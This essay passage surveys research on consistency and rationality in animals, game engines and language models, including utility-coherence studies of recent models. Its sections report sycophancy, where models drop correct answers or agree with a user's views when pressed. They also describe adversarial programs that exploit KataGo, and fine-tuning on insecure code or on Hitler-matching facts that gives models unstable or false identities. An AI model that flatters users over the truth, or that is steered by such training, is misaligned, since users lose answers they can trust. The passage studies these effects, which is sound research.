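Monkeys do less well on the independence axiom, which most people violate in the Allais paradox. In *Risky choice*, three rhesus monkeys made thousands of choices between gambles. They rarely reversed a preference, perhaps because they had so much practice, but the strength of their preferences shifted about as much as it does in people. Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues (2023) compared the two species directly in *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys* and found that they made similar risky choices. Most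 people consider monkeys less intelligent than humans, so this fits Stanovich and West's finding that more able people are no less prone to violate the axiom.

In 2006 Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos taught capuchin monkeys to use small metal discs as money to buy food. When the price of one food fell, the monkeys bought more of it, and their purchases were consistent with GARP. But they also seemed to dislike losses. One experimenter always showed a monkey one piece of apple and another always showed two, but both then gave one or two pieces with equal probability. The monkeys chose the experimenter who showed one piece about 70% of the time, apparently because they treated a second piece from that experimenter as a bonus and a missing piece from the other as a loss.

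Alan Silberberg and colleagues questioned this interpretation in 2008. Removing a piece of apple takes time, so the monkeys may have been avoiding a delay, and preferring to eat sooner isn't inconsistent. In a different study, *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects*, seven capuchins at first had no clear preference between two brands of food. When one brand became cheaper, six of them chose it at least 94% of the time and the seventh chose it 70% of the time. People often think a wine tastes better if it costs more, but the four capuchins that finished the experiment showed no such effect.

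### Whether animals avoid the sunk-cost error

Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton argued in 1999 that adults often continue with something because they have already paid for it, but that animals and young children avoid this sunk-cost error. Britain and France, for example, kept paying for the supersonic airliner Concorde after its commercial prospects had become poor. Arkes and Ayton examined reports of similar behaviour in animals and found no clear case. In one experiment they cited, older children were more willing to buy a ticket if they imagined having lost money than if they imagined having lost a ticket of the same value. The type of loss made little difference to the youngest children's choices.

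The proposed explanation is that adults have learned a rule against waste and apply it too broadly. If so, a greater ability to think in rules could make people less rational in some situations, which would count against the claim that intelligence brings consistency.

Later experiments suggest that animals make the error after all. In 2018 Brian Sweis, David Redish and colleagues had mice and rats wait for food and people wait for short videos. In all three species, the longer an individual had already waited, the more likely it was to keep waiting, even when the time remaining was the same. Julia Watzek and Sarah Brosnan reported in 2020 that most of the capuchins and rhesus monkeys they tested persisted longer with a joystick task the more effort they had already put into it.

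Torben Ott and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a selection effect could produce the result of Sweis and colleagues. For example, in 100 trials, a mouse might be very hungry in half and never give up, and less hungry in the other half, with a 50% chance of leaving in each five-second period. It leaves in the first period in 25 trials. After ten seconds it is still waiting in about 62, but it is very hungry in 50 of these, so it leaves in the next period in only about 10% of them. The longer the mouse has waited, the more likely it is to stay, even though it ignores the time it has already spent. It is therefore still unclear how often animals commit the error, but Arkes and Ayton's contrast with adult humans looks much weaker than it did in 1999.

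### When inconsistent choices help an animal survive

Hunger can also explain some failures of the decoy test. Researchers must train animals by letting them try the options, and a bird that has spent time on a poor option may have eaten less. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik tested this with starlings in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*. The decoy affected the birds' choices only when it also led to differences in their energy reserves. A bird can reasonably want different things when it is hungry than when it is full.

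Even an animal in the same state may have a good reason to change its choice when its options change. Suppose a finch can feed on an open lawn, which is safe but has few seeds, or in a hedge, which has more seeds but sometimes hides a cat. The finch feeds in the hedge because it needs enough fat to survive a cold night. Then someone hangs a feeder full of seeds where the cat often sits. The feeder is too dangerous for everyday use, but the finch could go there if it were about to starve. It therefore needs less fat in reserve and can feed on the lawn instead. Adding the feeder has changed the finch's choice between the lawn and the hedge, even though the finch hardly ever uses the feeder.

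In 2007 the biologists Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer used a mathematical model to show that an animal maximising its long-term survival can violate transitivity. If the animal will face the same two options again, each option can insure against the risks of the other. The best choice at a given moment then depends on which pair is on offer, so the animal's choices may not fit any single ranking.

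The economist Herbert Gintis said of a related model that such choices only seem inconsistent, because the animal really has more than three options (Santa Fe Institute, 2014). For the finch, feeding on the lawn with a feeder in reserve is a different option from feeding on the lawn without one. Thornley made a similar move when he counted disappointment as part of the outcome in the Allais paradox. Redefining the options or outcomes in this way risks making any behaviour count as consistent. Biologists can limit this risk by checking whether the supposed reason for a choice exists, as Schuck-Paim and colleagues did by removing the differences in energy reserves.

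In 2006, Alex Kacelnik, who worked on the starling experiment, distinguished three meanings of "rationality", which help to separate these disputes. Psychologists and philosophers usually call a belief or action rational if it results from sound reasoning. Economists call choices rational if they are consistent with maximising some utility function, whatever that function is and however the agent decides. Biologists call behaviour rational if it maximises fitness, roughly an animal's success in passing on its genes.

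An ant colony that ignores a decoy chooses rationally by the economist's standard, although it probably hasn't reasoned about anything. The finch may fail a simple version of the economist's test but pass the biologist's. A monk who keeps a vow of celibacy may reason well and choose consistently, but his choice will usually count as irrational in the biological sense because he has no children.

Kacelnik's distinction also shows why transitive choices are poor evidence of logical reasoning. In a transitive inference task, an animal learns from rewards to choose A over B, B over C, and so on, and then has to choose between two options it has never seen paired. It could infer the answer from the order, but *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training* (2025) reports that bees relied on how strongly they associated each odour with a reward. This could sometimes lead them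 to the correct choice without any inference.

### Whether more intelligent species are more consistent

The number of neurons these organisms have doesn't predict how consistent their choices are. The slime mould has none, yet its choices between pairs of foods were transitive. Those of gray jays, which belong to the crow family and remember where they have hidden food, were not. Trained rhesus monkeys pass tests of transitivity and don't change their choice between two bundles when a third is added, but humans, with far larger brains, often choose differently when a seller adds a decoy.

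Results also vary between close relatives and within a single species. Frog-eating bats ignore a decoy when they choose among frog calls, but a decoy changes the preferences of a fruit-eating bat species when it chooses among fruits. Context affects hummingbirds' choices when flowers differ in the volume or concentration of nectar, but not when they differ in length. One experiment therefore can't measure how consistent a species is in general.

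The experiments are also hard to compare. The monkeys made thousands of choices and so had time to learn what each option was worth, while the slime moulds faced an unfamiliar set of foods. If people had only one attempt and monkeys had a thousand, even a large difference in consistency might reflect practice more than intelligence.

Biologists don't agree on how to rank species by intelligence. The psychologist Euan Macphail argued in the 1980s that nobody had shown any difference in general intelligence among non-human vertebrates, because an animal may fail a test through poor eyesight or lack of interest. In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 36 species on two tasks that required self-control, and found that those with larger brains tended to do better. But self-control is only one ability, and a bird that stores food may need an excellent memory for places more than skill at puzzles.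 *Continual decision‐making dynamics across biological organisms*, a review from December 2025, favours comparing the decision rules of different organisms, including plants and slime moulds, over concentrating on closely related animals with brains.

The human correlation between intelligence and rationality describes differences among people, so a fairer comparison would look at differences among individuals of one animal species. Most animal experiments are too small for this. With 15 bees, 12 jays or three monkeys, even a correlation as strong as the human one would be hard to distinguish from chance. Researchers would need to give a few hundred animals of the same species several tests of learning and several tests of consistent choice, while controlling each animal's hunger and experience.

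## Logical contradictions in game engines and language models

Computer programs avoid two problems with animal experiments. Researchers can test one program hundreds of thousands of times, and the best chess and Go programs clearly play far better than any person. If very strong performance required logical consistency, these programs should almost never contradict themselves. Some learned by playing against themselves instead of studying human games, so their contradictions can't have come from people.

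### Contradictions in a chess engine

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that learned by self-play. It combines a neural network, which estimates who is winning, with a search through possible sequences of moves. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win).

The true value of most chess positions is unknown, so nobody can check these ratings directly. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) instead compares ratings that should agree. For example, rotating the board doesn't change a position's value if there are no pawns and neither player can castle. If Leela rates such a position 0.6 and the rotated version 0.1, at least one rating must be wrong.

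| Change that should not affect the rating | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

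A difference of 0.5 is a quarter of the whole scale. Such contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela's estimate fell to 0%, because the move gave White a chance to checkmate. Leela was most consistent when the two sides swapped positions, probably because its designers chose to always give the network the board from the point of view of the player to move.

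Leela's ratings contradicted each other less often when it searched further, but the improvement was slow. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. If that trend continued, a 100-fold reduction would take about 160 to 6,000 times as much search. Fluri and colleagues also looked for contradictions with a program that repeatedly altered positions to make the ratings disagree more. It found up to nine times as many large contradictions as a random search. Stockfish, another superhuman engine with a different method of search, also failed each type of check in some positions.

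Leela can win despite these contradictions because it only has to find a good move in the current position, and a game doesn't require it to rate the same position rotated. More search improved both Leela's play and its consistency, which supports the claim that stronger play tends to go with greater consistency. But the results refute the claim that superhuman play requires complete consistency.

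### Simple strategies that beat Go programs

An opponent can exploit some weaknesses of this kind. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and let it use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The training took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training.

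The attacker learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the stones. KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 continuations per move, but the attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. When KataGo examined ten million, which can take over an hour per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

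Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start.

Misjudging a ring of stones is a mistake about Go and not necessarily a logical contradiction, but it is relevant to the argument that intelligent agents will remove weaknesses others could exploit. KataGo's training penalised losses, but KataGo played against itself, so it was not penalised for a weakness that neither side had learned to exploit.

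*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The table shows how often these attackers won when the defended program examined 65,536 continuations per move.

| Defence | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developer added positions from earlier attacks to its training | 56% |
| KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds | 42% |
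| A new program used a different type of neural network | 78% |

With the defences, KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker, and new attacks became harder to find. One attack that took little compute won 81% of games against the program from the nine rounds when the program searched little, but only 4% when it searched eight times further. But the defences seem to have taught KataGo to avoid particular losses without giving it a general understanding of rings. The new attacks used rings of other sizes or placed different stones inside them, and Tseng and colleagues report that people find all the versions about equally easy to defend against.

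### Belief bias in language models

Language models make mistakes that look more human. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave people and several language models the same syllogisms and versions of Wason's card problem. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. People and models both showed belief bias, and both tended to do better on the card problem when the rule described a realistic situation.

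The models were also less certain of their answers to syllogisms that people took longer to solve. In the Wason selection task, however, they chose the right cards more often than people did, and were less likely to make the usual human error of picking the two cards that the rule mentions.

The models in this study, which include GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, are now old. The larger ones were generally more accurate but did not always show less belief bias. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes studies from 2024 with a similar result, in which larger models made fewer mistakes on syllogisms but were still prone to the same biases as people. A model can become more accurate without becoming less biased if it improves equally on believable and unbelievable arguments.

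Newer models also tend to hold on to their earlier conclusions. Suppose a model learns that birds normally fly and that Tweety is a bird, and concludes that Tweety flies. If it then learns that Tweety is a penguin, it should withdraw the conclusion. *DERELAB* (2026) tested revisions like this and found a statistically significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B, which gives some support to the view that more thought brings more consistency, but this is only one model.

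### Contradictory answers

Arcuschin and colleagues asked models both whether X exceeds Y and whether Y exceeds X, and the more capable models contradicted themselves far less in this test. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, showed a clear pattern of contradictory answers on 13% of the pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2.17%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking did so on 0.04%, or about two pairs, which was even lower than DeepSeek-R1's rate.

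Even so, 2026 models still sometimes contradict themselves on easy questions, as GPT-5.4's mistakes on Gu and Chen's reworded questions show. Models that have improved at comparing sizes can therefore still get other simple questions wrong, such as those with a double negation.

A change of wording or facts can also change a model's decision in an obviously unreasonable way. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects, then asked again with the suspects' criminal records altered. In 78 cases, or 5%, it denied bail to the suspect but granted it to an otherwise identical person with a worse record.

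### Forecasts that cannot all be right

Forecasts can be tested for consistency before anyone knows the right answers. Fluri and colleagues asked two OpenAI models about future events and counted how often the models' answers strongly violated four consistency rules.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that something will and will not happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
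| Some quantities, such as the 100-metre world record, can only move in one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule requires that the chance of A given B, times the chance of B, equal the chance of B given A, times the chance of A, because both products are the chance that A and B will both happen. GPT-4 improved least on this rule, but the rows are not strictly comparable because a gap of 4 percentage points between the two products counted as a strong violation, while the first two rules allowed gaps of up to 20 points. Random variation between attempts explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the test with reworded questions.

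Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, put different kinds of violation on one scale with a version of the Dutch book. They imagined that a model's probabilities were prices in a small betting market and calculated the profit a trader could guarantee. If the model gives an event a probability p and its opposite a probability q, the guaranteed profit in dollars is

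V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The formula gives zero when p and q add up to 1. The forecaster described earlier, who gave both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6, would lose about 4 cents. If she lowered one probability to 0.5, she would lose about 1 cent, the threshold Paleka and colleagues set for a failure.

By this standard, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed 52% to 58% of the checks that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, depending on the set of questions. It failed about 24% of the checks that the probability of two events both happening fits the probability of each. A good reasoning model in 2024 was therefore often incoherent about probabilities. These figures don't mean that o1-mini was less consistent than GPT-4, because the threshold for failure was much stricter than the one applied to GPT-4.

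Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues found that the correlation between a model's overall inconsistency and its forecasting error ranged from 0.49 to 0.85. The correlation was highest, at 0.92, for a check on conditional probabilities. For the simple check on an event and its opposite, it was positive with one set of questions and negative with another, perhaps partly because a forecaster can pass that check by answering 50% every time. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few models and that better models may simply be better at both tasks.

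In two studies, correcting one kind of contradiction did not reliably reduce others, which suggests that consistency is not a single skill. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question before answering. Its strong violations of the rule about opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those from rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and those of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted its answers to fit together. The adjustments made the forecaster more consistent on the rules they targeted, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other rules or its accuracy.

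The effects of training may carry over to more tasks than the effects of corrections made afterwards. Andrews describes a 2026 study by Qiu and colleagues, who trained models to imitate a program that follows Bayes' rule. The models became much better at updating their probabilities, and the improvement carried over to new tasks.

### Yielding to users

A model may also contradict itself because its user disagrees. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2023 that when they replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to Claude 1.3's answers, it wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Changing one's mind isn't always inconsistent, and an objection from a knowledgeable person is a reason to check, but this objection contained no argument or new fact and had the same effect on correct answers.

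Among early models, larger ones showed this tendency more strongly. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave models a short biography of a user and then a question on which people disagree. The largest models chose the answer that suited the user over 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and about research on language. Larger models are better at working out what a user thinks, so they are also better able to agree.

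Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, tested a milder kind of pressure on recent OpenAI and Anthropic models. They asked 20 short factual questions in different ways, including neutrally, with a promise of reward, and with a threat of punishment. The leading models gave highly consistent answers. But a model can't infer from a threat which answer the user wants, so threats are easier to resist than a user who insists on a particular mistake.

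Yielding to users is a problem for the claim that intelligence brings consistency, because it may be an effective way to pursue a goal. A model whose training rewards approval can get more of it by giving contradictory answers, agreeing with one user and later with that user's opponent, much as an employee might agree with a manager's changing opinions.

### Whether success in mathematics carries over

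Mathematics seems to demand more consistency than any other subject, since one contradiction ruins a proof. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems run by the organisation Epoch AI. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, the best score was about 5% when this part of the benchmark appeared in July 2025, although Epoch has since corrected the problems. FrontierMath checks only final answers, by computer, so a high score doesn't guarantee that every step was valid.

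Still, a model that gets 97.6% of answers right must be very good at keeping its claims consistent within a single piece of mathematics. If a solution needs 100 steps and any mistake makes the answer wrong, the model can make a mistake on only about one step in 4,000 to reach that score, unless it catches and corrects its mistakes.

It's less clear that this skill extends to other beliefs. A mathematical problem states its assumptions, and a contradiction usually prevents the solver from finding the answer, so the model gets a clear signal during training that something went wrong. If someone asks about a river today and a salt flat tomorrow, the model gets no such signal when its answers conflict. The same difference matters for people, who show less belief bias when told to reason only from the premises.

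Logical skill can also be narrow in expert mathematicians. Lampinen and colleagues cite research in which both mathematics undergraduates and academic mathematicians solved fewer than half of the abstract versions of Wason's four-card problem. Their training probably helped, since most people do much worse, but it did not make the problem easy.

Evidence from forecasting suggests that skills transfer when two tasks use similar reasoning. Training a model to follow Bayes' rule helped it with new problems about updating beliefs. Training in mathematics might likewise help a model avoid claiming both that X is larger than Y and that Y is larger than X. Such training would be less likely to stop a user's flattery from changing the model's answers, because the model may be able to produce the right answer and still give another. Developers could test this by asking a model the same everyday questions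 before and after extra mathematics training.

### What language models inherit from people

Language models learn first from text that people wrote, and usually then from people's ratings of their answers. Lampinen and colleagues suggest two ways this training could produce belief bias. Models may copy the bad arguments they find in human writing. Or they may develop the bias for the same reason people do, because most conclusions people encounter are believable, so expecting a believable conclusion usually helps. In a language model, that expectation makes next-word predictions more accurate. To separate these explanations, the researchers propose changing the training data and rewards and checking whether the bias remains.

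The tendency to agree with users could also come from either stage of training. Sharma and colleagues found that when people chose between two answers, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of their choice. Training on such choices would reward agreement. But Perez and colleagues found a similar amount of agreement in models that had not yet learned from human ratings, so human text alone seems enough to produce it.

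Leela and KataGo show that a system can contradict itself or have strange weaknesses even if it never learned from human games. But their mistakes are less human than those of language models. A chess player would not expect a position's value to change when the board is turned, and Go amateurs can defend rings of stones that KataGo misjudges. Human text may therefore affect which mistakes a language model makes more than whether it makes any.

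This limits what we can learn about intelligence in general from language models. Suppose larger models are better at imitating skilled writers, and skilled writers contradict themselves less. Larger models would then be both more capable and more consistent, but only because they had reproduced a correlation found among people. Reasoning models are somewhat better evidence, because developers also reward them for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, even if a person would have reasoned differently. They are still trained first on human text, so they are less independent of us than a chess engine trained only by playing itself.

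Contradictions are also harder to interpret in language models than in people, because the same model can write as a weather forecaster or an astrologer, and the two characters need not agree. Andrews therefore recommends giving a model one role for each set of questions and testing consistency only within that role.

Some models lack even one stable character. Asked 20 times who it was, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 identified itself the same way every time. But when Graham and colleagues asked a version further trained on insecure computer code, its answers fell into five incompatible identities. Another version had been trained on harmless-looking facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. It often claimed to be Hitler, but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" The version trained on insecure code also scored 16 points lower on a school mathematics test than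 before. The version trained on the Hitler facts did no worse, so narrow training can badly damage a model's consistency about itself without harming its mathematics.

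## Whether more capable language models have more coherent preferences

A language model could answer every factual question without contradicting itself and still prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. The argument about catastrophic risk depends more on a model's preferences than on its factual answers, because it concerns what a machine would try to bring about. Several teams have had models make thousands of choices and checked whether a single utility function could explain them. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that one largely could, and that larger models had more coherent preferences. Later tests found many failures of coherence, and the relationship between coherence and model size depended on what the test measured.

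### How researchers turn choices into a utility function

Researchers usually test a model's preferences by showing it two outcomes labelled A and B and asking for the letter of the one it prefers. Mazeika and colleagues used 510 outcomes on subjects from personal finances to world politics. One choice was between saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. Many models tend to choose whichever option comes first, so careful researchers ask each question in both orders and combine the answers.

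They then look for one number for each outcome, its utility, so that the numbers together predict the choices. In a common version of this method, the chance that the model picks A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

If A and B have the same utility, the predicted chance that the model chooses A is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if A's utility is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. A computer adjusts the utilities until the predictions match the model's actual choices as closely as possible.

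Suppose a model picks tea over coffee in 73% of attempts and coffee over juice in 73%. Utilities of 2 for tea, 1 for coffee and 0 for juice explain both figures and predict that it will pick tea over juice in 88% of attempts. If it instead picks juice over tea in 73% of attempts, its choices form a cycle, and the best fit gives all three drinks the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair. How well utilities fit a model's choices is therefore a measure of coherence. A good fit also lets researchers predict choices they never asked about, which is useful because 510 outcomes form almost 130,000 pairs.

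Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this formula is more than an approximation for a language model. The software uses the same formula to convert the model's scores for possible next words into probabilities. If the developer has published the model, a researcher can read the scores for "A" and "B" directly instead of asking the same question many times. This doesn't guarantee coherence, because the scores always rank the options within one question but can change from one question to the next. A model's answers to three separate questions can therefore still form a cycle.

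### Larger models and forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models' choices were transitive, whether the models valued a gamble at its expected utility, and whether their rates of exchange between goods were consistent with each other. They concluded that models form increasingly coherent values as they become more capable. *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, an AI Safety Newsletter summary from the Center for AI Safety, where the work originated, presents this as a challenge to the view that a model's answers merely reflect biases in its training data.

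A utility function that fits such answers is not enough to show that the model has a goal. The model is choosing between descriptions of the world, and it gives up nothing by choosing. A woman may sincerely say she would rather see peace abroad than a new park in her town, and then spend every weekend campaigning for the park.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, object to forcing models to choose between options. They report that the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues did not replicate when a model could also answer that it was indifferent. Someone who doesn't care which of two cafés she eats at will still name one if she has to, and if she names the same one every time, her answers will look like a firm preference.

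This objection weakens the original result without overturning it. If a model's forced choices were pure noise, no utility function would fit them well, so the good fit shows that the model has consistent leanings. But a forced choice can't show how much the difference matters to the model. A neutral answer could mean that the model values the two outcomes equally, or that it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, in which case a small improvement to one outcome would not settle the choice. It could also mean that the developer trained the model not to rank lives by nationality.

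Khan and colleagues also found that unimportant changes to a questionnaire can alter the values a model expresses. They put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five leading models of the time, sometimes reversing the order of the answers or asking for an answer's number instead of its text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical variation between countries, which was about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. A utility function that closely fits a model's answers in one format could therefore differ noticeably from one that fits its answers in another.

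### Whether a better option ever does worse

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, designed a harder test using the outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. They changed one feature of an outcome to make three worse versions and three better ones. For example, if the original outcome is that a town gets a clinic that treats most common illnesses, the worst version might be a clinic that can only dress wounds, and the best a clinic with specialists and no waiting list. The model then compared each of the seven versions 20 times with an unrelated outcome, such as a new park.

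If the model's preferences are coherent, it should never pick the clinic less often when the clinic gets better. A model that prefers the best clinic to the ordinary one, but picks the ordinary clinic over the park and the park over the best clinic, seems to have the same problem as the drinker.

The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the versions, people corrected some of them, and GPT-5.5 checked that each version was better than the last. Ajayi and colleagues kept 100 of 146 sets and compared each with 30 unrelated outcomes, which gave 3,000 tests per model. They ran 16 configurations, counting a model with and without extended reasoning as two. On average, the models got the whole order right in 59.5% of tests. This is well short of full coherence but far better than chance, since seven different rates in random order would rise at every step only once in 5,040 tests. The table shows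 the results for eight of the models.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | Not available |
| Ministral-3B | 58.2% | Not available |

Size did not predict these scores. GPT-5.4 is the largest of the three OpenAI models but did worse than Mini both with and without reasoning. Llama and Ministral are small models that cannot use extended reasoning, yet they did about as well as GPT-5.4 did with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that small models may gain coherence from distillation, which means training a small model to copy a larger one, but they did not test this. Reasoning raised the scores of five of the six models that could run with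 or without it, and lowered GLM-4.5's score.

The same models recognised the better version 97.3% of the time on average when they saw two side by side. They made mistakes when they compared each version separately with something else. People show a similar pattern on the Linda problem, where intelligence helps only when they see both statements together. When a model sees only one version of the clinic at a time, nothing prompts it to consider how it would have judged the others.

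### How a good fit can hide reversals

Mazeika et al. and Ajayi et al. reached different conclusions partly because a utility function can fit choices very well despite reversals. Suppose there are only five versions of the clinic, and a model picks them over the park at rates of 0.50, 0.70, 0.69, 0.85 and 0.90. The model fails the strict test because it picks the third version slightly less often than the second, even though the third is better.

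A method called isotonic regression finds the curve that never falls and lies closest to these rates. It replaces 0.70 and 0.69 with their average, 0.695, and leaves the other rates alone. The squared errors add up to 2 × 0.005² = 0.00005. The squared distances of the five rates from their mean of 0.728 add up to about 0.0987. The usual measure of fit is therefore

R² = 1 − 0.00005/0.0987 ≈ 0.9995,

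where 1 would be a perfect fit. In the study of 16 configurations, this measure averaged 0.932. Knowing how good a version was also helped to predict choices that Ajayi and colleagues had held back, for about 95% of the sets. The models clearly respond to improvements in an outcome, but their responses don't add up to a consistent ranking.

The strict test also has weaknesses. With 20 attempts per comparison, a single different answer can turn a pass into a failure. A model can also pass when the improvements don't affect its choices. For example, a model that always prefers curing a disease to any kind of clinic will pick all seven versions of the clinic 0% of the time, and it passes because the rate never falls. This may have raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6, which was the highest. Its rates changed little from one version to the next, and with reasoning on, a statistical test found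 a clear trend in only 58.0% of its comparisons, against an average of 77.2%.

Reversals also don't prove that the models in this study have cyclical preferences, because their preferences may instead be incomplete. An agent with a preferential gap between the egg and the album might take the egg over the album on one occasion, and the album over the egg plus a dollar on another. Neither choice violates its preferences, because it has none between those options. Cyclical and incomplete preferences would both count against the claim that a single utility function governs the models' choices, but only cyclical ones would leave the models open to the kind of exploitation that an intelligent agent is supposed to avoid.

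Results varied widely with the subject of the choice. With reasoning on, the models got the order right in 89% of tests about life and species, but only 39% of those about personal freedom and 43% about religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, but only one of the 100 sets concerned religion, three concerned personal freedom and four concerned life and species, so a few badly chosen outcomes could have produced the same pattern.

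### Choices between investments

Buchanan and Foster tested preferences about money, which are easier to put on a single scale. They asked twelve models to choose between portfolios described only by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with one letter and could not reason first. They always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and their choices were nearly always transitive. When two choices among three portfolios implied an order, eleven of the models followed it in the third choice at least 95.7% of the time. The exception, Claude 4.5 Haiku, did so 85.7% of the time.

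The models did worse on a decoy test like the one for bees and jays. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than both originals and measured how much this changed the odds of choosing one original over the other. They converted the change into an index where 1 means no change. The table compares smaller and larger models from the same developers, though some pairs also differ in generation.

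| Smaller and larger model | Transitivity | Decoy index |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3: 8B and 14B | 0.957 and 0.983 | 0.644 and 0.322 |
| Llama 3.1: 8B and 70B | 0.994 and 1.000 | 0.920 and 0.763 |
| Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 4 31B | 0.986 and 0.968 | 0.327 and 0.122 |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 1.000 and 1.000 | 0.586 and 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.857 and 1.000 | 0.498 and 0.503 |

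The larger model had the higher transitivity score in three of the five pairs and the lower score in one. On the decoy test, it did worse in four pairs and about the same in the fifth. Whether larger models seemed to have more or less coherent preferences therefore depended on the test.

An index of 0.122 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15. If a model favours one portfolio by 1,000 to 1, this change reduces the odds to 67 to 1, and the model will still nearly always choose the same portfolio. If it favours the portfolio by only 3 to 1, the same change could make it favour the other by 5 to 1. Buchanan and Foster therefore conclude that a model's ranking is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not, and that this instability matters mainly when two options are close.

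The index may also penalise models for having strong preferences. One extra unit of utility multiplies the odds of choosing a portfolio by 4.4 in Gemma 4, but by only 1.04 in the smaller Llama model. A model that hardly reacts to anything will also hardly react to a decoy, which may be why this Llama model has the best score. But this can't explain the difference between OpenAI's two models, because GPT-4o's estimated reaction to utility was no stronger than GPT-4o mini's.

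Coherent models can also disagree about what to choose. Buchanan and Foster describe each model's preferences with the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures how much the model dislikes risk. They estimated β at 0.007 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for GPT-4o mini. Suppose the choice is between a return of 6% with a standard deviation of 10% and a return of 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. For GPT-4o, the utilities are about 5.0 and 2.4, so it should favour the safer portfolio. For GPT-4o mini they are about 5.5 and 6.5, so it should favour the riskier one. Someone who lets a model invest for her may therefore take much more or less risk depending on which model she uses, even if each chooses consistently.

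### Reasoning and the arithmetic of gambles

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Many models violated them, but those that reasoned before answering did so less often, whatever their size or developer. Qwen3-4B, a small model, came close to maximising expected winnings when it could reason. A model that maximises expected winnings takes a 10% chance of $100 over a certain $5, because the gamble is worth $10 on average.

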